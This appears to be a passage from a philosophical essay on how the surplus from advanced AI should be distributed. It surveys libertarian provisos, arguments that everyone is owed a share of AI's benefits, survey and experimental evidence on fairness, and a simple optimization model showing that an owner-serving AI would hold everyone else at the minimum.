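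Electricity, land and chips are different, because what one data centre uses is not available to another. Steiner's charge would apply to the natural resources among them from the first unit, while Nozick's proviso would apply only if controllers bought so much that others fell below the baseline. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, suggests that single firms' growing control of scarce computing power may become a Lockean concern. Locke's rule against spoilage doesn't fit the case easily, because the firms would probably use all the computing power they controlled. Frazier thinks the more important question is whether researchers and others would have enough left for basic research.

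Nozick's remarks on patents suggest a time limit on exclusive rights to build AI. A patent stops people from using something they might have invented themselves, so he proposed that it should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken. If other developers would have built an equivalent AI two years later, a controller with the exclusive right to build such systems could justly keep that right for about two years. The limit would not affect a controller who kept one model private while others were free to build their own.

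### Whose labour is in the machine

Frazier mainly wants to protect AI from government interference and uses Locke's labour argument to do so. People increasingly adapt AI tools to their own values and goals, and future agents may draw on a user's emails, files and messages. Frazier argues that such a tool is partly the product of the user's labour and deserves protection as property. This Lockean case for private ownership of AI doesn't favour the controller in particular. If adapting an assistant gives its user a property claim, the user can assert it against the company that runs the assistant as well as against the state.

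The engineers who build a model have a more obvious labour claim, which they normally sell to their employer. But labour is only one input. Peter Vallentyne argues in *On Mack on Locke on Property* that someone who owns all the factors of production owns the product, but that self-ownership alone does not give anyone ownership of the natural resources among them. Steiner similarly compares a title to a pedigree, because a claim to a manufactured thing is only as good as the claims to everything that went into it.

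The labour argument also weakens as machines do more of the work. Cohen observed that inequality is harder to defend the less labour contributes to the value of what people have, which counts against a controller whose holding grows without further effort. Nozick's best-known complaint about redistributive taxation is that it is on a par with forced labour. Otsuka replies that the complaint is really about property rights. This reply is especially apt here because taxing what an AI produces need not make anyone work longer. The controller can still object to the tax, but only by showing a good title to the AI and its inputs.

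### Paine's ground rent and the enclosure of work

AI may also take over work that people used to sell. In *AI automation is enclosure* (2025), Vipra compares this to the enclosure of common land in England, where landowners fenced off fields that villagers had the right to use. Between 1793 and 1815 alone, they enclosed 8.9 percent of the country's land. Vipra argues that AI encloses "economically relevant intellectual capacity", the ability to use one's mind and earn from it. Factories hired many of the villagers who lost their land, but Vipra expects no comparable source of jobs for people whose intellectual work AI replaces. Vipra deliberately takes AI companies' claims about their technology at face value and asks what would follow.

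Vipra's remedy comes from Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Paine thought the earth was originally the common property of humanity. In his view, cultivators were entitled to the improvements they made but not to the land itself, so they owed everyone else a ground rent. He proposed a 10 percent tax on inherited property to pay each person a lump sum at 21 and a yearly pension from the age of 50. He considered these payments a right, not charity. Vipra proposes a similar rent on the data developers use to train models, to fund a basic income.

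Paine used two standards that can give different results. The first is that nobody should be worse off than if they had been born before civilization began, which is close to Nozick's baseline and just as low. The second is that everyone is part-owner of the land, so even a prosperous person is due some rent. Only the second, which is closer to Steiner's view, gives people a continuing share of growth.

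Automation probably does not enclose a commons in the same sense. Fences kept villagers from using the pasture. AI takes away workers' customers, who were always free to buy from someone else, but workers can still use their intellect. Vipra acknowledges that villagers had legal rights to the land, whereas workers have only a de facto right to earn from their intellect. Nozick would classify this loss of customers as ordinary competition. The analogy with enclosure works better for data and land, which developers do take and use, and Vipra's tax falls on data. But Vipra presents data only as a stand-in for intellectual capacity, and concedes that it would stop being a good one if developers learned to train models without much of it.

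A different argument reaches a similar result from Nozick's own premises. According to Cohen, Nozick defends capitalism on the ground that people without property get more by selling their labour than they could have got in a state of nature. Their wages make up for the loss of free access to land. Competition from AI may wrong nobody by itself, but if it removes wages while the land stays in private hands, the compensation stops. On Cohen's reading, Nozick could reply that people whose labour nobody will buy would have died in a state of nature anyway, but that reply fails for healthy adults who could have hunted or farmed. Owners would have to let them use some land or pay them enough to make up the difference.

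### Whether a guaranteed income would be enough

Suppose nobody will buy the work of the 99, and the controller guarantees each of them 5 units a year. This satisfies Nozick's proviso if unowned land would have yielded 1 unit. The French socialist Charles Fourier thought society owed people a guaranteed minimum because civilization had taken away their freedom to gather food and hunt. Nozick replied that this claim was too strong, since compensation is due only to people for whom civilization was a net loss. On his view, the controller could cut the guarantee from 5 units to 1 without doing the 99 an injustice.

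The controller would owe more if the baseline were set just before automation. If the 99 had each earned 7 units from their work, a guarantee of 5 would leave each of them 2 units short. Covering the shortfall would cost 198 units and leave the controller with 307. Vipra suggests that a rent should at least equal what people would have earned, minus the value of the free time they gain. For someone who would have earned 7 units and values that time at 2, the rent would be at least 5. Vipra is unsure whether such a calculation would yield an adequate basic income. The calculation also would not give people a share of later growth, because their old earnings stay the same however much the AI produces.

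Mack's condition depends more on the form of the guarantee. Narveson, discussing Mack, imagines a person whom others feed intravenously forever and who never has to make any effort. This person might be no worse off in welfare than someone who works for a living, but has no economic opportunity. The 99 would be in a similar position if an AI delivered food and medicine to them while the controller owned all the land and tools. If they received money instead, and the controller was willing to sell them land, tools or computing power, they could still act on the world and might have no complaint under Mack's proviso.

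Steiner's equal shares would be paid as a basic income or a single grant of capital, but their size would not depend on need. If natural resources accounted for only 300 of the 1,000 units, each person would receive 3, which is below the minimum. Steiner's proviso can therefore require far more than a guaranteed minimum, or less. Steiner also regards a single grant as less paternalistic than an income, but people who spent or lost the grant could later fall below the minimum.

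On Otsuka's account, 5 units would not be enough while the controller had 505. With no market for their labour, the 99 would be like the disabled islanders, and would need assets that brought in a generous income for life. Assets like the beach bring in income only if someone wants to use them. If the AI ran on the 99's land and energy, the controller would have to pay them. But if the controller needed nothing they owned, they would get nothing through voluntary exchange, and equality would require some form of compulsion.

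For Wendt, 5 units are enough if they let people pursue projects, which probably takes more than food and shelter. Without any proviso, the controller would not owe the 99 even that. A controller who defends keeping the 505 units by claiming that whoever gets there first may keep everything therefore has no reason of justice to keep providing the 5 units.

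## The claim that everyone is owed a share of AI's benefits

Nozick would let a medical researcher refuse to sell a new drug except on the researcher's own terms. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They hid the instrument from rivals for more than three generations. Other doctors adopted forceps only after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn, who had independently invented a similar device, demonstrated his in 1723. Nozick's rule would seem to permit the Chamberlens' secrecy too, because anyone could buy metal and work out a design. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the Chamberlens with Volvo, which in 1959 let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

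Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies, including people who had no direct part in making them. People benefit materially only if they receive goods, services or money, so the opportunity to buy something is not enough. A technology counts as advanced if it profoundly affects many parts of life and can be expected to create enormous value when distributed and used well. Electricity is the standard example, and they expect AI to qualify. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer to which the claim would apply. The paper was released in July 2026, and no published reply seems to have appeared yet, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise many objections themselves.

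They give five arguments, none of which they think is decisive alone. The arguments differ in how far they reach.

| Argument | Who has a claim | Which technologies | Where the claim ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People with unmet basic rights | Those that are necessary, or the best practical means, for fulfilling rights | When nobody's rights go unmet |
| Beneficence | Everyone | Any that can do great good | No fixed cap |
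| Circumstances of birth | Anyone with worse prospects through bad luck | All | No cap while unchosen inequality lasts |
| Shared knowledge | Contributors, and in practice everyone | Any that draw on shared knowledge | Depends on whether contributors are due a price or a share |
| Global economic institutions | Everyone living under unjust global rules | Any that can help correct injustice | Depends on what global justice requires |

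### Human rights and the need for other premises

The human rights argument supports the most urgent claims. If a medicine is the only way to stop an epidemic, people's right to it usually overrides the owner's exclusive control. AI is rarely the only way to fulfil a right today, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh propose a looser test, which a technology meets if it is the best feasible way. They cite mobile phones, which have supported incomes, education and public health in poorer countries without the overheads of other kinds of aid. States have the first duty to provide such things, but when they fail, the duty can pass to whoever is most able to help, which could be a company that controls an advanced AI.

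However, they accept that these claims are capped, so the human rights argument cannot support their central claim if everyone's rights are met. The same limit applies to an AI whose instructions protect human rights but don't cover distribution. Anyone who thinks the AI should share the surplus has to add a premise about beneficence, fairness, contribution or justice.

### The right to share in scientific advancement

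One human right might entitle people to more than their basic needs. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes a similar right binding. Shaver (2015), in *The Right to Science*, points out that other rights already cover essential medicines, clean water and food, so a separate right to science must have a purpose beyond basic needs. The drafters put the right to science beside the right to take part in culture, which also concerns the kind of life people lead more than their survival.

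Shaver proposes a minimum, access to "essential technologies", but treats it as a floor from which states should keep moving upward. The list of essential technologies also grows over time. Nobody could have claimed a right to antiretroviral drugs before doctors knew of HIV, but these drugs are now an obvious candidate. Writing as a United Nations expert on cultural rights, Shaheed likewise argued in *The right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications* (2012) that everyone should have the innovations essential for a life with dignity. She added that people must have access to science as a whole, not only to particular results.

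The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors compliance with the Covenant, took a similar view in *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020). It told states to ensure "equal access to the applications of science", particularly where other rights depend on it. Equal access is more than a minimum, but the obligations that states must put first are narrower, and include access to the applications that are critical to health and other rights. Plozza's *The Human Right to Science* argues that courts can enforce the right and concentrates on its core content. The part of the right that is easiest to enforce may therefore be the closest to a sufficiency floor.

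The right also concerns the products of science more than the money they earn. The committee's examples of material benefits are vaccinations, fertilizers and instruments. Suppose the controller's AI designs a treatment that slows ageing, and the controller charges 6 units for it. The 99 cannot buy it because they have only 5 units each. They could object under Article 27 even if nobody needed the treatment to reach the minimum. But if the controller supplied it to everyone free, they would lose that objection, and the controller could keep the rest of the surplus. Article 27 therefore supports access to technology beyond what people need to reach the minimum, but gives the 99 no general claim to income from it.

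Even the claim to access has limits. Article 27 also protects the material interests of authors, and the committee accepts that patents encourage research. It wants states to prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. It also wants the benefits of science shared abroad "with due incentives and regulations".

### What sharing costs the developer

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh turn to beneficence for an argument without a cap. They rely on a weaker principle than act consequentialism, namely that people ought to achieve something extraordinarily good if they can do so with little sacrifice.

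Developers could object that the cost is not minor, since building advanced AI takes huge effort and expense. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that cost should be judged relative to the gain, and that sharing AI's benefits would do vast good. This makes the weaker principle much less attractive. People who reject consequentialism can accept a duty to help at minor cost because it leaves them most of what they have. If any cost counts as minor when the gain is large enough, developers might have to give up nearly everything. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute cost to the giver always matters, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that his view needs further study.

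It would be better to separate the cost of building an AI from the cost of sharing what it produces. A tax system could let developers recover their investment, with a fair return, before it took anything. Giving each of the 99 one more unit would cost the controller 99 units. That is about a fifth of the controller's 505 units in A, but only about 1 percent of the controller's 9,505 units when output reaches 10,000. The weaker principle can therefore require more sharing as output grows, even if nobody may impose a large cost on the controller.

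The weaker principle applies only when the good is extraordinary, so it has a limit, though not a fixed one. Another 5 units might transform the life of someone who has 5 but would do little for someone who has 500. An act consequentialist would keep sharing as long as a unit did more good for the recipient than for the controller.

### The luck of birth

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than a child born in a high-income country. Like Temkin, they think it unfair for people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and they argue that those who are better off should help correct this. On this view, those who are worse off would still have a claim to help after everyone's basic needs were met.

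Critics can agree that such luck is unfair but deny that people who did not cause it have a duty to do anything about it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly maintain their position, replying that fairness matters in ordinary moral life and that duties of justice can have other sources too. Their reply will not persuade someone who thinks, like Nozick, that we owe redress only to people we have wronged.

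The argument also doesn't show that everyone is owed a share of AI's benefits. It favours people with poor prospects, so it gives no claim to someone born rich in a rich country. And it gives the unlucky a claim to better prospects, which a government could satisfy with oil revenue instead of AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology is an especially powerful way to change people's opportunities, and that adequate transfers of other resources are not happening. These are good reasons to use AI to reduce inequality, but they depend on what else governments do.

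In the 100-person community, the argument applies to the surplus only to the extent that the controller was lucky. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that people may deserve what they create through effort and skill, but they also note that discoveries often depend on chance, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin. A controller whose research succeeded may have worked no harder than a rival whose research failed.

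### The shared stock of knowledge

The argument from knowledge most directly challenges a developer's claim to have made the AI alone. Computing rests on the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and AI companies also depend on public research, schools, data, power grids and world trade. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude from this that science is a practice many generations have sustained, and that those who take from its knowledge should give something back. They also conclude that everyone who contributes to the practice today should get something in return.

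Nozick denied that receiving a benefit creates a debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system to entertain everyone and assign each resident a day to run it. He thought that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to the scheme does not have to give up a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are unlike this resident because they seek out public knowledge, use it on an industrial scale and make money from it. They add that Nozick was discussing obligations that others may enforce, so developers might still have a duty of fairness that nobody may force them to fulfil.

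The first reply works against a developer who claims to be a passive beneficiary, but active use does not always create a debt either. A novelist may spend years reading in public libraries and earn a fortune from what she learned, yet few people think this entitles everyone to a share of her royalties. It also matters whom developers should repay. Leibniz and Boole are dead, so the debt is to the practice of science, and a developer could repay it by publishing research or funding schools. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think publication alone is often inadequate, and recommend investing in the education, health and well-being of people who will support science in future. That would spread the benefits widely, but the aim is to sustain science, which may not require a payment to every person.

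The second reply matters for a controller who needs the goodwill of the 99 but not their consent. If Nozick's point is only about enforcement, the controller may have a duty to share even if a government has no right to tax the surplus.

Living contributors raise a different problem, because companies have already paid many of them through wages, taxes and purchases. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that this payment has been fair and widespread, and mention miners of rare earth minerals, teachers and transport workers. Their doubt is reasonable for a badly paid miner, but it gives a well-paid chip designer no further claim unless contributors are owed more than a fair price.

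Whether people who contribute to AI are suppliers or partners determines whether the argument caps what they are owed. A supplier is owed a fixed price however much the buyer later earns, whereas a partner is owed a share of the proceeds. Suppose 99 people supplied data and labour worth 3 units each, and output then rose from 1,000 to 10,000 units without further contributions from them. As suppliers they would still be owed 3 units each, but as partners with a fixed percentage they would be owed ten times as much as before. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal to fair reciprocity, which sounds more like partnership, but they do not show that ordinary buying and selling makes people partners.

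Some people, such as young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, seem to have contributed nothing. One answer is that all humanity owns the earth's natural resources, as Paine and Steiner held, but this replaces the argument from knowledge with an argument from ownership. The other answer is that nobody can trace every contribution, so developers can best meet their obligations by ensuring that everyone benefits. This is sensible policy when records are poor, but it doesn't give a newborn a claim based on contribution. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest treating spending on children as an investment in future knowledge, but this again treats the benefit to the child as a means to something else.

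The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, also bases its claim on this shared inheritance. Its signatories call for an AI dividend, paid as a permanent, unconditional income floor. If the floor were 5 units, A would provide it. The campaign opposes concentrated wealth, but a floor alone would not prevent it. A claim based on inheritance also gives no obvious reason to limit the heirs' share to a fixed income.

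### Justice in the world economy

The last argument resembles those of Beitz and Pogge. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy has the same three features Abizadeh identified in domestic institutions (cooperation, coercion and profound effects on people's lives), so it must meet standards of justice. They think it fails even modest ones, since 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children are stunted. In their view, technology companies share the duty to put this right because they profit from the world economy and have the power to change people's lives.

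The argument's modest standards make it easier to accept, but they may also limit what people can claim. If global justice requires only that everyone's basic rights are secure, as David Miller argues, then this argument, like the human rights argument, supports no claim to the surplus beyond that. Supporting such a claim would take a stronger principle, such as Beitz's global difference principle. The present economy violates both principles, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not have to choose between them today, but they would have to if an AI secured everyone's minimum.

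### Which distributions the claim excludes

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only an exclusive right to benefit, which is a weaker conclusion than the phrase "belong to the world" suggests. They allow developers to receive more than others in return for their effort, investment or larger contribution. They hold that "something significant is owed to all" in almost any world like ours, but don't say how much. The amount depends on unmet needs, the size of the benefit, people's contributions, past and present injustice, and whether governments are doing their part. They also leave open what form the share should take, which could include a trust that pays out part of AI's profits.

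Whether A satisfies the claim depends on what the 99 had before the AI arrived. If each already had 5 units, A gives them nothing from the AI and fails, while C gives each of them 3 more units and probably passes. But if all 100 people started with 1 unit each, A multiplies the income of the 99 by five. They receive 396 of the 900 new units and the controller receives 504. It would be hard to deny that the 99 have benefited materially, so A could pass too, and the central claim alone would give no reason to prefer C.

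The claim rules out some distributions that a minimum permits. Suppose a second advanced technology raises output to 10,000 units and the controller keeps the whole increase. Everyone still has at least 5 units, but the 99 gain nothing from the new technology, so the controller has taken the exclusive benefit that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject. The controller might respond by giving each of the 99 one more unit, which would raise their incomes by a fifth and use only 99 of the 9,000 new units. This benefit is significant compared with what the 99 had before, but very small compared with what the technology produced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say which comparison to use.

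## Whether people agree on anything beyond a minimum

Supporters of minimal norms often assume that agreement ends once everyone has enough. Surveys and experiments can test this claim about what people think. People could agree on a principle for dividing the surplus, such as priority for the worse off. Or they could agree only that everyone should get some of it, while having different reasons. That weaker agreement would be enough to reject distribution A, in which the controller takes the whole surplus.

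### Rules chosen without knowing one's place

Rawls argued that people who did not know their own position in society would choose the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize total welfare instead. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested both predictions on university students in groups of five. Each group discussed four rules and could add others:

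- Maximize the lowest income.
- Maximize the average income.
- Maximize the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum that the group sets.
- Maximize the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students first passed a test on the rules and made practice choices that paid a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then talked for an average of about 25 minutes and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters drew an income distribution that fitted the chosen rule and assigned each student to an income class at random. If the group could not agree, the experimenters drew a distribution at random without regard to any rule.

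The table shows the sample problem the students studied. Its averages assume that the income classes, from highest to lowest, contain 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 percent of the population. These sizes are reported in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts the experiment for AI agents.

| Distribution | Highest income | Lowest income | Average | A rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
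| 1 | $32,000 | $12,000 | $20,750 | Highest average |
| 2 | $28,000 | $13,000 | $19,150 | Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 |
| 3 | $31,000 | $14,000 | $19,850 | Highest average with a minimum of $14,000 |
| 4 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $18,050 | Highest minimum |

Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 chose a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the highest average, seven a limited gap and one the highest minimum. The students attended universities in Maryland, Florida, Manitoba and Warsaw, and a guaranteed minimum was the most popular rule in all four places. Seven Polish groups failed to agree, but their organizers had asked them to vote after five minutes.

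The groups differed over how high the minimum should be. It averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, and $19,700 in Poland. Basili and colleagues suggested choosing a threshold by vote, and voters might start as far apart as these groups were.

The payments were tiny compared with a lifetime's income, so Frohlich and Oppenheimer ran versions with larger differences between payments, and others in which students could lose part of a $40 credit. They also removed every mention of justice from some sessions, in case students were trying to please them. But they could not put students in the position of Rawls's imagined choosers, who do not know their own talents or values. Rawls also meant the difference principle to work alongside equal liberties and fair opportunities, which a choice between income tables leaves out.

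A more important limitation for the question of the surplus is that greater equality usually meant a lower average income. In the sample problem, moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 raises the lowest income by $1,000 but lowers the average by $1,800. Many students also worried that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work. In the 100-person community, by contrast, the average is 10 units in A, B and C, and everyone has at least 5. The students' favourite rule therefore ranks all three equally, since it requires the largest possible surplus but does not specify who should get it.

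One student wanted everyone to have the basics and added, "After that I don't really care." That is close to the negative thesis, but the vote doesn't show that most students agreed. Someone who chose a guaranteed minimum as insurance against a bad draw could still prefer B to A. Each person's expected income is 10 units in both, but in A, 99 people out of 100 end up with 5.

### Preferred shares of wealth

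For *Building a Better America* (2011), Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked Americans to estimate how much of the country's wealth each fifth of the population owned, and then to construct an ideal distribution. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Americans Think About Wealth* reports that the sample included more than 5,000 people from 47 states, and that people across parties and income levels preferred a more equal distribution.

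The first three rows of the table use figures from Harvard Magazine's *Michael Norton of HBS studies wealth inequality perceptions and preferences*. The other rows give the shares in the 100-person community, counting the controller in the richest fifth.

| Distribution | Share of richest fifth | Share of poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| US wealth, actual | More than 80% | 0.1% |
| US wealth, as respondents estimated it | Less than 60% | 3% |
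| US wealth, respondents' ideal | About a third | About 10% |
| A | 60% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 36% | 16% |
| A's rule, output of 10,000 | 96% | 1% |

The Russell Sage Foundation's *Perceptions of Wealth in America* quotes Norton and Ariely's conclusion that Americans would rather live in a country more like Sweden. In the respondents' ideal distribution, the richest fifth's share is close to its share in C and far below its share in A. The comparison is rough, because the respondents divided wealth and the example divides a year's output. The survey also did not stipulate that everyone already had enough. Some respondents may have wanted to take from the rich only because they thought the poor were in need, and might have stopped caring about shares once that need was met.

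The respondents also didn't know how anyone had acquired their wealth. In 2017 the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that unfairness bothers people more than inequality does. They wrote that when fairness and equality conflict, people "prefer fair inequality over unfair equality", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Study finds people are bothered by economic unfairness, not inequality*. This can explain why even the ideal distributions were unequal. But it doesn't give the controller a general defence, since people who care about fairness can object to an unfair division even when everyone has enough.

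### Unequal pay from luck and from merit

Economists have tested what people consider fair by letting them divide other people's pay. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited about 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway as spectators with nothing to gain. Each spectator decided the pay of two real online workers who had done the same task. One worker initially received $6 and the other nothing. The spectator could keep this split, equalize it or choose something in between.

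The experimenters told some spectators that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. They told a third group that the winner was picked by lottery, but that half of any money the spectators moved would be lost. On a scale from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (one worker gets everything), the Americans left an average inequality of 0.43 and the Norwegians 0.24. Both accepted much more inequality when it came from productivity, while the cost of redistribution made little difference.

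These choices come closer than the student experiments to testing how people think a surplus should be divided. The money was a bonus on top of a $2 participation fee, and nothing in the task suggested that the loser would go hungry without it. A spectator who cared only about everyone having enough would have had little reason to redistribute it.

The researchers later recruited more than 65,000 spectators in 60 countries through the 2018 Gallup World Poll. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) found that merit raised the accepted inequality by 0.26 on the same scale, while a cost of redistribution raised it by only 0.05. Spectators in Norway, Canada and the Netherlands left the least inequality when luck had decided the winner, and those in China, Vietnam and India left the most.

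In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) distinguished three types of spectators, the people who decided how to divide pay between workers. Egalitarians equalize pay even when one worker did better, meritocrats accept inequality only when it comes from performance, and libertarians accept it whether it comes from performance or luck. Each spectator made only one choice, so the researchers estimated the size of each group by comparing choices about inequality from luck with choices about inequality from performance. If 30 percent of a country's spectators accept inequality from luck and 70 percent accept it from performance, the estimate is 30 percent libertarians, 40 percent meritocrats and 30 percent egalitarians.

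By this method, 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians were meritocrats. The two countries differed mainly in that the United States had more libertarians and Norway more egalitarians. Meritocrats were rarer in poorer countries, and there were few in China or India. A majority in both China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study's publication in September 2026. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, said a follow-up found that Chinese five-year-olds were nearly as accepting of luck as Chinese adults. He also warned that "luck" means different things in different cultures.

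An egalitarian would choose B over A, while a libertarian could accept A if the controller had followed fair rules. A meritocrat would first ask how much of the output came from the controller's performance. In the researchers' model, a meritocrat thinks each person's share of earnings should match their share of production. This rule is easy to apply to two people correcting forms but harder to apply when a machine does nearly all the work. The experiments don't show whether people would credit the AI's output to its owner, to the engineers who built it or to nobody.

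People can accept the outcome of a fair lottery and still object to the inequality in their own country. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people worldwide think luck does more than merit to create inequality. Many also think the rich got rich by acting selfishly, according to Stockholm University's *Strong Belief that the Rich are Rich due to Selfishness*. In most of the 60 countries surveyed, respondents tended to call existing inequality unfair and to want their government to reduce it. The United States was the most striking exception. Respondents were judging countries where many people lack the essentials, so their answers do not show what they would want once everyone had enough.

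### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied Rawls's method to AI. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each participant harvested trees in a group of four, in which some members had much richer fields than others. The other three members were bots, though most participants were told the bots were human. Each participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping those who already had the best fields.

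In four of the studies, people who chose before learning their own position had between 2.2 and 9.3 times the odds of favouring the worst off, compared with people who knew their position. The fifth study labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words, and found no significant effect. The wording may therefore explain part of the effect in the other four.

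The researchers then moved participants to new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66 percent of those who first chose without knowing their position made the same choice again, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it.

These results seem to contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, in which almost no group chose to maximize the lowest income. But Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, and neither included a guaranteed minimum. Someone who wanted a decent minimum and then the largest possible harvest had to choose whichever principle came closer. The study shows that not knowing one's position increases concern for the worst off, but not how far that concern extends above a minimum.

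Researchers have since tested how language models divide goods. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's choices with those of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People tended to minimize inequality, but the models chose an allocation that benefited everyone equally only when it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody preferred someone else's share.

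That difference matters when people value different things, because a division can then be envy-free and still benefit some people more than others. It disappears when everyone wants the same units. In A, each of the 99 would prefer the controller's share to their own, so only B is envy-free. A model that kept to this standard would reject A, but a test with small sets of goods cannot show that the model would do so when directing a whole economy.

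*Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) had five models judge how one player split $30 with another. A model could accept the split and collect $10, or give up part of the $10 to wipe out the first player's earnings. DeepSeek-v3 often punished unequal splits, while Qwen-2.5 rarely did. Punishing left the second player no richer, so the test measured willingness to level down more than willingness to share. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and may choose differently.

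*Justice After Identity* (2026) offers a philosophical reason to consult language models. It suggests that a model might resemble Rawls's imagined chooser more closely than a person can, because it has no class or race of its own to set aside. But the paper stresses that models depend on human cultural data. If many models trained on similar text produced the same division, their agreement would be weak evidence that people in different cultures would choose it too.

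### Support for public stakes in AI companies

Few surveys have asked specifically about the gains from AI. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a publicly controlled fund, as a Senate bill by Bernie Sanders proposed. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, reports that 69 percent were in favour, and 64 percent when the question named Sanders.

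This is striking because the country stood out for its weak support for redistribution in the 60-country study. A stake in a company also differs from a guaranteed minimum because its value rises with the company's profits. But some respondents may have wanted control of the companies more than a share of the money. In the same poll, 81 percent wanted the government to be able to block risky AI systems, and 43 percent thought AI companies propose rules designed to benefit themselves. Support might also fall if respondents had to weigh the plan against its possible cost to investment or to their own pensions.

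### Agreement to share without agreement on why

None of these studies found a principle for distributing the surplus that most people accept, but people with different principles often want some redistribution. *Value in equality*, a 2025 policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, reports that 38.7 percent of respondents want to redistribute opportunities, 25.6 percent want to redistribute final outcomes and 35.2 percent want no redistribution. Together, the first two groups make up 64 percent of respondents. They may not all oppose A, because people who care only about opportunities might accept it if everyone had had a fair chance to become the controller.

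In *Preferences for redistributive justice*, Chanel, Luchini and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when participants voted on redistribution. The largest group, though not a majority, wanted to compensate people for their social background and for unavoidable bad luck, but not for low effort or gambles they had chosen to take. Participants who had done badly were more likely to vote in their own interest, but views about fairness mattered more overall.

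Researchers could better test whether agreement ends at the minimum by telling people that everyone already has enough, by a standard they accept, and then asking them to compare A, B and C. They should vary whether the controller built the AI, bought it, inherited it or was just the first to take control of it, and how much output would fall if others received a share. They should also ask people who reject equal division whether they still prefer C to A. This could reveal agreement on some sharing that researchers would miss if they only asked people to choose between rival principles.

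People would need to give the same answers after learning whether they were the controller or one of the 99. The answers would also have to come from many countries, including China and India, which have about a third of the world's population. If most people there also preferred C to A, even when the controller had merely been lucky, a norm requiring some sharing above the minimum could have wide support. If they accepted A, supporters of such a norm would have to defend it with an argument that many people reject.

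## Whether an optimizer holds people exactly at the minimum

Surveys record what people would choose, but an AI that directs a community's output will pursue whatever objective it has. Suppose the controller's AI aims to make the controller's share as large as possible while giving everyone the minimum. Its best plan is distribution A, in which each of the 99 others gets exactly 5 units, even if output grows tenfold. This follows from a few assumptions, and changing some of them leaves people better off.

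### Why every minimum binds

Let Y be total output, c the controller's share, x₁ to x₉₉ the incomes of the others, and f the minimum. The AI has to maximize c, subject to two conditions:

- c + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₉₉ = Y
- every x is at least f

The solution takes three steps.

1. Rearranging the first condition gives c = Y − (x₁ + … + x₉₉), so each unit that goes to one of the 99 costs the controller exactly one unit.
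2. If a plan gives somebody more than f, moving the excess to the controller raises c and leaves everyone at or above the minimum. That plan was therefore not the best one.
3. In the best plan, then, every x equals f, and c = Y − 99f.

With a minimum of 5 and an output of 1,000, this is distribution A. Output appears in the formula for c but not in the formula for x, so all growth goes to the controller. The minimum is a binding constraint, which means that an optimizer meets it exactly because exceeding it would lower the objective.

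Each constraint has a multiplier, a number that measures how much worse the best achievable result becomes when the constraint tightens by one unit. Here each multiplier is 1, so raising one person's minimum from 5 to 6 leaves the controller with 1 unit less, and raising everyone's leaves the controller with 99 units less. A multiplier of zero would mean that people were getting more than the minimum anyway.

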